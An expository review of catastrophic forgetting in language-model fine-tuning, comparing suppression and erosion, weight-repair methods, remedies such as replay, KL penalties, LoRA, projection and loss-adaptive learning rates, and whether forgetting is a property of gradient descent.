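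The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. After rescaling, a large shared shift makes the part that identifies the person smaller. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so training reduces it, and the model can also recall the facts in A again. When the researchers subtracted the average change from the logits of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

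Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, using 422 facts it already knew. Recall of these facts recovered when the new training was about invented people with random employers and birthplaces, but not when it was about which companies make real products. They suggest that a product's name is a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. However, the two datasets also differed in other ways.

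The facts were still largely retrievable in both cases. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by size. Removing the largest direction from each matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. This edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. Even so, partway through learning the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

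### Fast suppression and slow erosion

If training continues for long enough, the knowledge behind a suppressed ability can disappear too. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long this takes. They used an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly which rules a model had learned.

The grammar starts from one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on for four levels, which produces a sequence of 16 tokens. Each symbol has six possible pairs, which act as synonyms, so the grammar can produce about 11 trillion sequences. A transformer with 12.6 million weights learned the grammar over a million training steps. For fine-tuning, the researchers deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and trained the model only on sequences that used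 the remaining rules. They added no new rules, so any loss of ability came from narrowing the data.

They tracked three things:

- how often the model's own output used deleted rules
- whether its hidden state stayed the same when they replaced part of the input with a deleted synonym
- how well it predicted an allowed ending after a context containing deleted rules

The model's use of deleted rules fell quickly from 50% to almost zero. The lowest-level rules disappeared first, and each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. By the other two measures, the model continued to treat deleted rules as synonyms of the remaining ones, and this ability declined only after orders of magnitude more steps.

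Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a steady push from the gradient and the slow one to random noise between batches. Under Adam, t steps in the same direction move a weight by about ηt, where η is the learning rate. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels out and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore

with a steady push: distance / η

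with random noise: (distance / η)²

At a learning rate of 0.0001, covering a distance of 0.01 takes 100 steps under a steady push and 10,000 under noise. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it takes 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. In tests at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, the time to suppress the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose their internal representations was inversely proportional to its square, as the theory predicts.

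A further test ruled out continued suppression as the cause of the slow loss. The researchers changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing a token's probability down once it was about 3,000 times lower than that of the model's top choice. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values delayed or prevented the decay, while strong weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, sped it up.

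Experiments on the same model also showed weaknesses in two of the tests for suppression. In one test, the researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, to see whether it would use such rules again. It almost always completed the sequence with allowed rules, even while its representations of the deleted rules were intact. Failing to recover an ability by prompting therefore doesn't prove that the ability was erased.

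Relearning time also includes both the time to undo suppression and the time to rebuild anything the model has lost. In a single run, relearning took longer after more fine-tuning, and this increase began while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. After the fast loss but before the slow one, the model relearned the upper three levels of rules faster than an untrained model learned them. After the slow loss, it kept this advantage only at the top level.

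The researchers repeated the study with a 34-million-weight model pretrained on text that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then trained it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but when they reintroduced French at step 100, it relearned the language almost at once. When they waited until step 1,000 or later, it took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had only ever learned English. Experiments with English and Turkish showed a similar pattern of fast and slow loss.

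### Repairing the weights

Some methods restore old abilities by editing the fine-tuned weights without further training. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, May 2026) introduced DG-Hard, which needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It splits the change in each weight matrix into directions, keeps the large ones and discards the rest as noise. In a square matrix, it keeps directions more than about 2.9 times the median size.

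Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks and tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three percentage points and raised 55 by at least that much. The repair method DG-Hard recovered an average of 80.9% of the lost points while keeping 97.3% of the accuracy on the new tasks and 73.1% of the gains on the other benchmarks. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut Qwen's score on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 93.0% to 1.1%, and DG-Hard brought it back to about 82%.

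The table compares DG-Hard with WiSE-FT, a simpler method that averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Original fall (percentage points) | Scores affected | Recovered by DG-Hard | Recovered by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 19 | 74.6% | 65.1% |
| 10–20 | 7 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 20–40 | 3 | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| More than 40 | 1 | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Averaging did slightly better on the larger drops but kept only 55.8% of the incidental gains. DG-Hard also restored some lost safety behaviour. Training Llama on a common-sense task lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84.0%.

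These results show that the model didn't have to lose most of the abilities it lost to keep what it had learned in fine-tuning. They can't show that the fine-tuned weights still contained those abilities, because the method uses a copy of the starting model. Reverting every weight to its starting value would restore all the abilities, even if fine-tuning had erased them completely.

Palit and colleagues' edit is better evidence of suppression, although it also uses the starting weights. It changes only one direction in each matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that change can be described with about 8,000 numbers, while the whole matrix has 16.8 million. A correction this small is unlikely to put back hundreds of separate facts.

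The two edits are also nearly opposites, since DG-Hard keeps the largest directions and Palit and colleagues remove the very largest. The edits may repair different kinds of damage. Palit and colleagues' edit removes a shift shared by many facts, while DG-Hard may remove scattered noise like the kind Luo and colleagues blame for slow erosion.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network that corrects the model's final hidden state. For Qwen2.5-7B, this network has 9.6 million weights, about 0.13% of the model's own. Across six fine-tuned models, it raised average scores on general benchmarks to 93.4% of their level before fine-tuning, while keeping 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' scores on the new tasks. But the researchers used labelled examples of general tasks to develop the corrections, so they may have retaught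 some abilities rather than recovered them. The models had also been fine-tuned with LoRA, which left their original weights intact.

Some of the damage is hard to repair. Han and colleagues recovered little of the lost ability by editing the output weights after training, and Palit and colleagues' edit did not fix the slow decline in recall of old facts.

### Traces too weak to use

A probe can find information that is of little use to the model. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost but not erased*, using speech-recognition models to imitate children adopted into a country with a different language. They trained a model on German speech and then switched it to French. Within 4,000 updates, its accuracy in predicting German text from speech fell to 25.9%, about the same as with shuffled audio (25.4%).

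Traces of German were still detectable after much longer French training. A simple classifier could identify German speech sounds more accurately from this model's early layers than from those of a model trained only on French. Part of that advantage came from having learned a language related to German, since a model that had switched from English to French showed some of it too.

The traces helped the model relearn German only slightly. It reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model. By this measure, most of its German was gone, although a probe could still find some of it. The researchers had switched languages before the model finished learning German, so a model might retain more of a language it had learned more thoroughly.

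Luo and colleagues' probe is more convincing because they trained it only on sequences that used the remaining rules, then tested it on the deleted ones. It could succeed only if the model still represented both sets of rules in the same way. Their model could also still use the deleted rules to predict what came next.

### Short and long fine-tuning

Suppression seems to account for most of the sudden loss in short fine-tuning runs, while erosion matters more in long ones. How many steps erosion takes depends heavily on the learning rate. In the bilingual model, trained at a learning rate of 0.00006, French became hard to recover somewhere between 100 and 1,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues began fine-tuning at a rate 12 times lower. If the inverse-square rule applied to both models, the same erosion would take 144 times as many steps, or between 14,400 and 144,000. Their model lost about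 4% of the facts over a run of 62,500 steps, which is at least compatible with that estimate.

The same arithmetic gives 3,600 to 36,000 steps at OLMo 2's peak fine-tuning rate of 0.00001. With 256 examples per batch, one pass through 3,000 legal questions takes about 12 steps, far too few for much erosion of this kind. One pass through a million examples takes about 3,900 steps, near the lower end of that range. These figures are a rough guide because the models and data differ so much. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with up to 1.5 billion weights to use only certain code formats, they saw separate fast and slow losses in only some cases.

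Forgetting depends on the content of the new data as well as the length of training. When Palit and colleagues' small transformer was trained on new facts with answers from both halves, it forgot gradually, fact by fact, from the start of a run of only 1,200 steps.

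## What the remedies show about the cause

Each remedy for forgetting changes one part of training, so its results test an explanation of why models forget. If models forget because the loss leaves out old tasks, adding those tasks to the loss should prevent forgetting. If they forget because the weights move too far or in harmful directions, limiting that movement should help even without old data. A useful remedy must also let the model learn the new task, since a learning rate of zero prevents all forgetting only by preventing all learning.

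### Putting old tasks back into the loss

Replay mixes old-task data into the new training. If a share p of the training text comes from the pretraining data, the average loss becomes

(1 − p) × new-task loss + p × pretraining loss

With replay, the gradient includes the old tasks, so later steps can repair damage from earlier ones. Training in the two-weight example then ends at (3, −1), which fits both tasks, instead of (3, 1). This happens with any amount of replay, but a smaller share makes it slower. With 1% replay and a learning rate of 0.1, the error on the old task still rises at first, then halves about every 700 steps.

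In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay language models need. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, court documents and code. They varied the amount of new text and the share of replay, from 0 to 5%, and evaluated each run when its loss on unseen new-task text was lowest. A 1% share of replay prevented most of the forgetting and hardly affected the new-task loss. When new data were scarce, some replay also improved performance on the new task by reducing overfitting.

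A single formula predicted the pretraining loss after fine-tuning to within about 0.5% on average:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct new-task tokens, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. B measures how much replay helps. For a set of maths problems, B was 9,135 and α was 0.74, so 1% replay divides the middle term by about 28. For the smallest model and 30 million maths tokens, the formula gives a rise of about 1.8 nats without replay and 0.12 with it. For Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text more closely, 1% replay only halves the middle term.

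E is about 0.05 nats for every kind of text, and replay doesn't remove it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate and fine-tuning used a higher one, which undid some of the benefit of lowering it. Training on only more pretraining text at that higher rate would also raise the loss, so this part of the rise is not interference from a new task.

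These results show that the models had enough capacity to model both kinds of text, and that ordinary gradient steps preserved performance on the old text once the loss included it. The experiments used small models and measured prediction loss, not abilities such as translation. Replay also needs varied old data. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pretraining text, long runs repeated it so often that the model overfitted to it. Most people who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

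### Penalising change

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old data with a summary of how much each weight matters to the old task. Before fine-tuning, the developer runs old examples through the model and computes an importance Fᵢ for each weight: the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs. Training then minimises

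new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (weightᵢ − starting weightᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving an important weight costs more than moving an unimportant one.

The penalty approximates the curvature of the old loss, but it uses only one number per weight, so it can't represent how weights work together. In the two-weight example, both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, training ends at (2, 1), where the new answer is 2 instead of 3 and the old answer is 3 instead of 2. A larger λ protects the old answer only by preventing the model from learning the new one. The solution that fits both tasks, (3, −1), requires lowering the second weight to cancel the rise in the first, and the penalty discourages that change too.

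Computing the importances also requires old data, which is why Han and colleagues left the method out of their comparison. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to rebuild a sample that represents all of a language model's pretraining text.

A simpler penalty, L2, penalizes changes to all weights equally and needs no old data. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean, L2 reduced forgetting by 64% but also reduced learning by 15%. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Qwen3-4B learned facts about 200 invented authors. L2 reduced its average drop on four general tests from 9.6 to 5.4 points without lowering its new-task accuracy of 83.5%. So some of the weight changes in ordinary fine-tuning cause forgetting without helping the model learn.

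A KL penalty restricts the model's outputs instead of its weights. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiment, it prevented 96% of the forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning. Chavan and colleagues found that a weak KL penalty did not prevent forgetting, and a strong one limited learning without preserving old abilities. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* points out that the usual penalty acts only on new-task prompts, where the model has to change.

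The result from Chavan and colleagues complicates the case for RL's Razor, which links forgetting to KL divergence on the new task. If the divergence itself caused the forgetting, limiting it directly should have worked better than it did for them. The cause may instead be some other change that usually accompanies the divergence.

### Matching only the coarse probabilities

Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, proposed a looser KL penalty in November 2026. They compare the two models only after flattening their probabilities:

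new-task loss + λ × KL(starting model at temperature T‖current model at temperature T)

Applying a temperature T means dividing every logit by T before the softmax. For the earlier logits of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "the", a temperature of 2.5 changes the probabilities from 84%, 11% and 4% to 57%, 26% and 17%. At T = 1, the penalty is an ordinary KL penalty. As T grows, both distributions approach uniform and the penalty approaches zero, leaving ordinary fine-tuning.

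The temperature changes the relative penalties for different mistakes. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Lyon" from 2 to 4, the KL divergence is 0.32 nats at T = 1 but only 0.07 at T = 2.5. If it lowers the logit of "the" from 1 to −1, the divergence is 0.047 nats at T = 1 and 0.038 at T = 2.5. A higher temperature gives the model much more freedom to promote a new answer, while still discouraging it from pushing unlikely tokens down. That could counter the drift of unused tokens that Han and colleagues observed.

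Daras and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 20,000 varied instructions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its instruction-following score from 56.2 to 77.1 but lowered its score on MATH from 48.5 to 38.7 and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 70.7 to 65.2. With temperature matching, the model scored 71.7 for following instructions, 53.5 on MATH and 69.2 on TriviaQA, and training took about 10% more computation. Choosing a separate temperature for each data source raised the instruction-following score to 78.6 and kept most of the other benefits.

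Temperature matching does more than slow learning down. In a longer experiment with about 215,000 examples, a model trained with temperature matching scored 73.4 for instructions after six passes through the data, while an ordinary model reached 71.0 after two. Further ordinary training lowered all seven other scores, but the temperature-matched model's scores stayed within about two points of their values after two passes.

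An ordinary KL penalty also helped in these experiments. It improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score by 17.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 20.3% for temperature matching. The data may be one reason Han and Chavan's results were different. The instructions here came from 21 sources, so a penalty on those prompts probably covered many old abilities that a penalty on Korean text or finance questions would miss.

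### Limiting the rank of the update

LoRA limits the update to a few directions in each weight matrix, without regard to what those directions do. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They tested coding with HumanEval, maths with GSM8K, and old abilities with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. The table gives their results for LoRA with a high rank of 256. New-task scores are the best from any point in training, and old-task scores come from late in training.

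| New data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old tasks, full | Old tasks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code (20 billion tokens) | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Web pages about maths (up to 20 billion tokens) | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA preserved old abilities much better than full fine-tuning when the new data were code, but made almost no difference when they were maths. At the lower ranks that most developers use, the model forgot less but also learned less. After training on coding questions and answers, LoRA of rank 64 scored 50.9% on the old tests, compared with 41.4% for full fine-tuning. But it solved 41.7% of the HumanEval problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best.

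More recent results also suggest that restricting updates to low rank is not enough to prevent forgetting. When Qwen3-4B learned about the invented authors, LoRA came within about a point of full fine-tuning on the new task but still lost 7.4 points on old ones, while full fine-tuning lost 9.6. Palit and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is because LoRA can change several directions in each matrix, whereas a single direction in each was enough to cause most of the sudden loss in their models.

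### Keeping updates away from important directions

Chavan and colleagues restrict the update to directions that they expect old abilities to use least. Their method, Subspace Tuning, works in four steps:

1. Split each starting weight matrix by singular value decomposition into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction that the matrix responds to, an output direction that it produces, and a strength.
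2. Protect the strongest 99% of these pairs.
3. Let the optimiser compute its usual update, ΔW.
4. Remove every part of the update that involves a protected input or output direction, and apply the rest.

If the columns of U and V are the protected output and input directions, and I is the identity matrix, the model receives

(I − UUᵀ) × ΔW × (I − VVᵀ)

In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this leaves 41 free directions on each side. The update can vary in only 41 × 41 = 1,681 independent ways, compared with the 65,536 numbers in a rank-8 LoRA. Chavan and colleagues can recompute the directions during training, which gives the model new room to learn but weakens the protection.

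Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked reasoning in four fields, and used five general tests to measure the abilities it already had. The table shows the results when they recomputed the directions every ten steps.

| New task | Score before | Score after, ordinary | Score after, projected | Old-task loss, ordinary | Old-task loss, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 25.5 | 0.8 |
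| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 5.3 |
| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 44.7 | 9.8 |

With fixed directions, the models lost fewer than four points on the old tasks in every field, but they finished below their starting scores in pathology and medicine.

Chavan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on where in weight space the update lands, but one of their experiments suggests that the update's size also matters. In that experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 steps on eight easy sentence completions, such as naming the capital of France, and measured the loss on unrelated sentences.

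| What they projected | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the update | 0% | 3.28 |
| The update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting only the gradient doesn't keep the update out of the protected directions, because Adam rescales each weight separately and so turns the step back towards them. Projecting both the gradient and the update kept the update entirely within the permitted directions, but it did more damage than the version in which 69% of the update went into the protected ones.

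The likely reason is the length of the step. Adam scales a small projected gradient back up to a step of roughly normal size, but if it receives the full gradient, the projection then removes most of the step. Keeping 1% of the directions on each side would shorten a step with no preferred direction about a hundredfold. Subspace Tuning may therefore work partly as a much lower learning rate. Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that the best learning rate may differ between their method and ordinary fine-tuning, and that a fully tuned comparison is still to come.

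The software company Red Hat already offers a related method commercially, called orthogonal subspace fine-tuning. By Red Hat's account, the method reserves about 70% of the model for existing abilities at the recommended setting. The company reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 48.4% on eight tasks after learning them in sequence this way, compared with 23.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. In Chavan and colleagues' tests, though, this method and a LoRA version of projection each lost 18 to 26 points on old tasks. For at least some tasks, recent experiments also contradict Red Hat's claim that developers can't fix forgetting by adjusting the learning rate.

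### Taking smaller steps

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that much of the forgetting in published comparisons comes from poorly chosen training settings. Developers usually pick the learning rate and batch size that give the best new-task score. Joshi and colleagues instead added the new-task gain to the change in old-task performance and chose the settings with the highest total.

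With Qwen2.5-7B, settings that better preserved performance on old tasks often scored only slightly lower on the new one. On a test of using software tools, two choices of settings differed by 1 point on the new task and 9 points on the old ones. In chemistry, choosing settings by new-task score alone gained another 2.2 points on the new task but lost 7.1 more on old tasks. Lower learning rates and smaller batches generally did best. A smaller batch gives the model more updates in the same number of passes over the data, so it can still learn the task at a lower learning rate.

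Joshi and colleagues also revisited one of the strongest results in favour of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had found a 38.5-point drop after supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Using different settings, Joshi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning could match the new-task score of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with essentially no forgetting.

Smaller steps were not enough for every task. On questions from the US bar exam, the best settings raised the new-task score by 23.3 points but lowered scores on old tasks by 9.9 points. When the researchers limited that loss to 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Lin and colleagues likewise concluded that no method they tried removes the trade-off completely. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiment, a constant low learning rate reduced learning by more than half.

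*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* disputes that a fixed low rate is the right answer. With the invented authors, a low rate reduced Qwen3-4B's old-task loss from 9.6 points to 1.5, but new-task accuracy fell from 83.5% to 65.8%. The paper proposes a schedule called FINCH, which varies the rate with the loss:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

The rule divides the base learning rate by the square root of the batch's average loss, so the rate is half the base rate at a loss of 4 and twice the base rate at 0.25. A small constant under the square root and a cap keep the rate from growing too large. The rule comes from the paper's upper bound on forgetting in one step. The gradient's length is at most proportional to the square root of the batch's loss, so dividing by that square root keeps the bound's main term constant.

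With FINCH, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the new task, and its old-task average rose by 0.1 points. Llama-3-8B reached 84.3% and its old-task average fell by 1.2 points, compared with 83.3% and a 9.0-point fall under ordinary fine-tuning. Across two models and three tasks, the total drop in old-task performance shrank from 61.9 points to 3.9. The settings for ordinary fine-tuning were chosen by new-task score, which probably made its forgetting look worse, but that can't explain how FINCH preserved so much old-task performance at nearly the same new-task accuracy. Updating the model slowly at the start, when the training loss is high, seems to help. Wang and colleagues found that this is also when a model learns the format of its new answers.

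These results show that models can learn a new task about equally well while forgetting very different amounts. Language models must therefore have many acceptable endpoints, unlike the two-weight example, where every suitable learning rate led to the same one. The size of the steps influences which endpoint a language model reaches.

Joshi and colleagues measured in three ways how far the weights had moved, and none of the measures distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from the others. The new-task loss during training didn't distinguish them either. Most of the damage appeared on tests where the model had to write code, solve maths problems, follow instructions or respond safely, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. That pattern would fit suppression, but Joshi and colleagues don't claim to explain the forgetting.

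### Training on the model's own answers

Self-distillation offers some of the protection of on-policy data when developers have only example answers for a task. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mentions a 2024 method that fine-tuned models on text they had generated, to bring the training data closer to their usual outputs. A newer version, SDFT, uses the model as its own teacher.

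For each question, the model being trained, or student, writes an answer. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model with the example answer added to its prompt. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

KL(teacher, given question, example and answer so far‖student, given question and answer so far)

If the question is 17 × 24 and the student begins a wrong solution, the teacher can assign more probability to a correction because its prompt contains the correct working. The student thus learns from the example without having to copy its wording.

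Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for SDFT and supervised fine-tuning based on old and new tasks together, then compared the two methods. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gain / loss | SDFT: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SDFT had a clear advantage only on the bar exam. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, it gained 18.5 points there, while supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. SDFT also left more room for error in choosing a learning rate, since the range between mild and catastrophic forgetting was wider.

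SDFT did not protect models that write out long reasoning. Qwen3-8B lost between 15 and 25 points on old tasks after SDFT in Chavan and colleagues' four fields. SDFT also introduced a new fault. After training on medical answers, a reasoning model referred to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt, presumably because the teacher's prompt had contained one.

On-policy training is neither necessary nor always sufficient to avoid forgetting. Carefully tuned supervised fine-tuning can prevent most forgetting on some tasks, and SDFT, which is on-policy, can still cause a lot. This weakens the conclusion that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because its data are fresh, although SDFT is a different method and may fail for different reasons.

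### Averaging the weights

Model merging needs no further training. Its simplest form is the averaging that Abro and Tahir compared with their own repair method:

merged weights = α × starting weights + (1 − α) × fine-tuned weights

If the old and new losses were quadratics with minima at the starting and fine-tuned weights respectively, the weights halfway between would remove three-quarters of the forgetting and keep three-quarters of the improvement. This happens in the two-weight example, where halfway between (1, 1) and (3, 1) each answer is off by 1 and each loss is 0.5 instead of 2.

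Real models don't reliably behave this way. Harmon and colleagues merged three fine-tuned models with their starting models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, mixing in even a small share of the starting weights made the model perform worse than the fine-tuned version, and for OpenThinker3-7B the damage was severe. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still lost some answers. Harmon and colleagues suggest that these models had moved farther from their starting points than those in earlier merging studies, many of which also combined eight or more models instead of two.

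Averaging also failed in the experiment with the invented authors. Qwen3-4B lost 15.7 points on old tasks after averaging, compared with 9.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers chose the settings with the best new-task score, so the averaged model may have come from a more aggressive run. But averaging recovered most of the lost points in Abro and Tahir's tests. Where averaging fails, the loss between the two sets of weights can't have the simple bowl shape that the quadratic formula assumes.

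Developers also merge specialised models by adding all their weight changes to one starting model. Chavan and colleagues did this with models for science, medicine and finance. The models they had trained by projection interfered with one another much less than models trained the ordinary way, which supports the idea that separate changes are safer when they avoid the strongest directions.

### Combining remedies

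Developers who train a model in stages tend to use several protections at once. InstructGPT combined a KL penalty with updates on pretraining text, and the OLMo 2 team lowered its learning rate for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data can also act as replay. The instruction set for OLMo 3, which Daras and colleagues used, contains about two million examples from 21 sources, so it exercises many abilities that a narrow set would leave out. But variety doesn't guarantee protection, since ordinary fine-tuning on 1% of that set lowered most scores for every Qwen3 model they tested.

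Combining remedies can work better than using one alone. When Chavan and colleagues added projection to SDFT and recomputed the directions every ten steps, Qwen3-8B lost 1.0 to 3.7 points on old tasks in the four fields and improved on every new task.

| Remedy | What it changes | What its success implies |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Adds old data to the loss | The model has room for both tasks, and gradient steps can keep both |
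| Weight penalties | Pull weights towards their starting values | Some harmful movement does nothing for the new task |
| KL penalties and temperature matching | Hold outputs near the starting model's | The new task doesn't require every change in the outputs |
| LoRA | Limits the rank of the update | Fewer directions can mean less damage, but often less learning too |
| Projection | Removes protected directions from each step | Direction matters, although shorter steps may explain part of the benefit |
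| Smaller or loss-adaptive steps | Change the size of each step | Equally good solutions to the new task differ in how much they forget |
| Self-distillation | Trains on the model's own answers | Forgetting depends partly on how far the training answers are from the model's own |
| Merging | Moves the weights back towards the start | The loss is roughly bowl-shaped between the two models |

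## Is forgetting a property of gradient descent?

The case for calling forgetting a property of gradient descent, and not a bug, rests on four premises:

1. The fine-tuning loss has no term for tasks that are missing from the data.
2. Each update follows that loss and nothing else.
3. Old and new tasks share weights.
4. Updates therefore change how the model does old tasks, and because the starting model is already well trained, most of these changes do harm.

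If all four are true, a model that loses its French while learning contract law shows the procedure working exactly as written.

Read strictly, the claim that forgetting is a property of gradient descent means that gradient descent always causes forgetting and that nothing else does. A looser reading is that gradient descent tends to cause forgetting, so that it happens under ordinary conditions unless something prevents it. Flammability is a property of petrol in this looser sense, even though petrol burns only when something lights it and wood burns too.

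A bug is normally a departure from the specification, such as a wrong sign in the update rule. Forgetting can happen without a bug, since the two-weight model forgot under a correctly applied rule. A more useful test is whether developers can remove the forgetting without impairing learning on the new task. If they can, the forgetting is a fault in the set-up, even if the code is correct.

### Testing the premises

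The premise that the loss leaves out earlier tasks is true by definition when the data are narrow, though a set of a million varied instructions leaves out much less than a set of legal questions. Developers can also make the premise false by adding old data or a penalty for changing the model.

In plain gradient descent, updates follow only the current loss, but most optimisers also use a running average of past gradients. Ruscio and colleagues compared single steps with and without this average in SmolLM2, eight updates into the new task. They kept the step length the same, so only the direction differed. The table shows how much each step changed each loss, in nats.

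| Run | Old task, average kept | Old task, average erased | New task, average kept | New task, average erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.22 | −0.41 |
| Adam, first run | +0.08 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.91 |
| Adam, second run | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.27 | −0.05 |

In the first Adam run, the stored gradients made the step worse for both tasks, and the step even raised the new-task loss. In the second, they made the step better for both. Ruscio and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the variation, so the cases don't show which outcome is more common. An update can clearly depart from the direction given by the current loss, but it still contains almost no information about the old task, because almost all the gradients in the average came from the new one.

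Many optimisers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and doesn't follow from the loss either. It seems to have little effect on forgetting. When Han and colleagues turned it off while training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean, the model forgot roughly as much as it did with weight decay on.

Shared weights allow a network to generalise. A lookup table that stored every answer separately would never forget, but it couldn't answer a question it hadn't stored. Even with shared weights, a model can lose old abilities through changes that the new task doesn't require. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, much of the forgetting came from changes to output vectors that weren't needed for learning Korean. Most of the learning took place elsewhere. Freezing weights with larger gradients in the inner layers removed between 9% and 41% of the learning, depending on the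 model.

The premise that most changes do harm is the weakest. It follows from the curvature formula if the old loss is at a minimum. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* points out that the old loss depends only on where the weights end up, however the optimiser chose the step. A step in a completely random direction then raises the old loss on average by

½ × (length of step)² × average curvature

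Near a minimum, even random changes to the weights increase the loss. But a pretrained model is near a minimum only for its average loss over all kinds of text, so individual abilities can still improve. In Abro and Tahir's tests, fine-tuning clearly raised more scores on other benchmarks than it lowered. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning usually harms other abilities, at least for benchmark scores after ordinary fine-tuning.

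### Models trained without gradients forget too

If gradients were the cause of forgetting, a training method that computes none should avoid it. Evolution strategies is such a method. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of them. At each step, the method makes about 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights and scores the copies' answers. It then updates the original model:

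new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σᵢ zᵢεᵢ

N is the number of copies, α is the step size, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and zᵢ is how far that copy's reward was above or below the average, in standard deviations. The weights therefore move towards noise that led to above-average rewards and away from noise that led to below-average ones.

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings. With evolution strategies, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution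 strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

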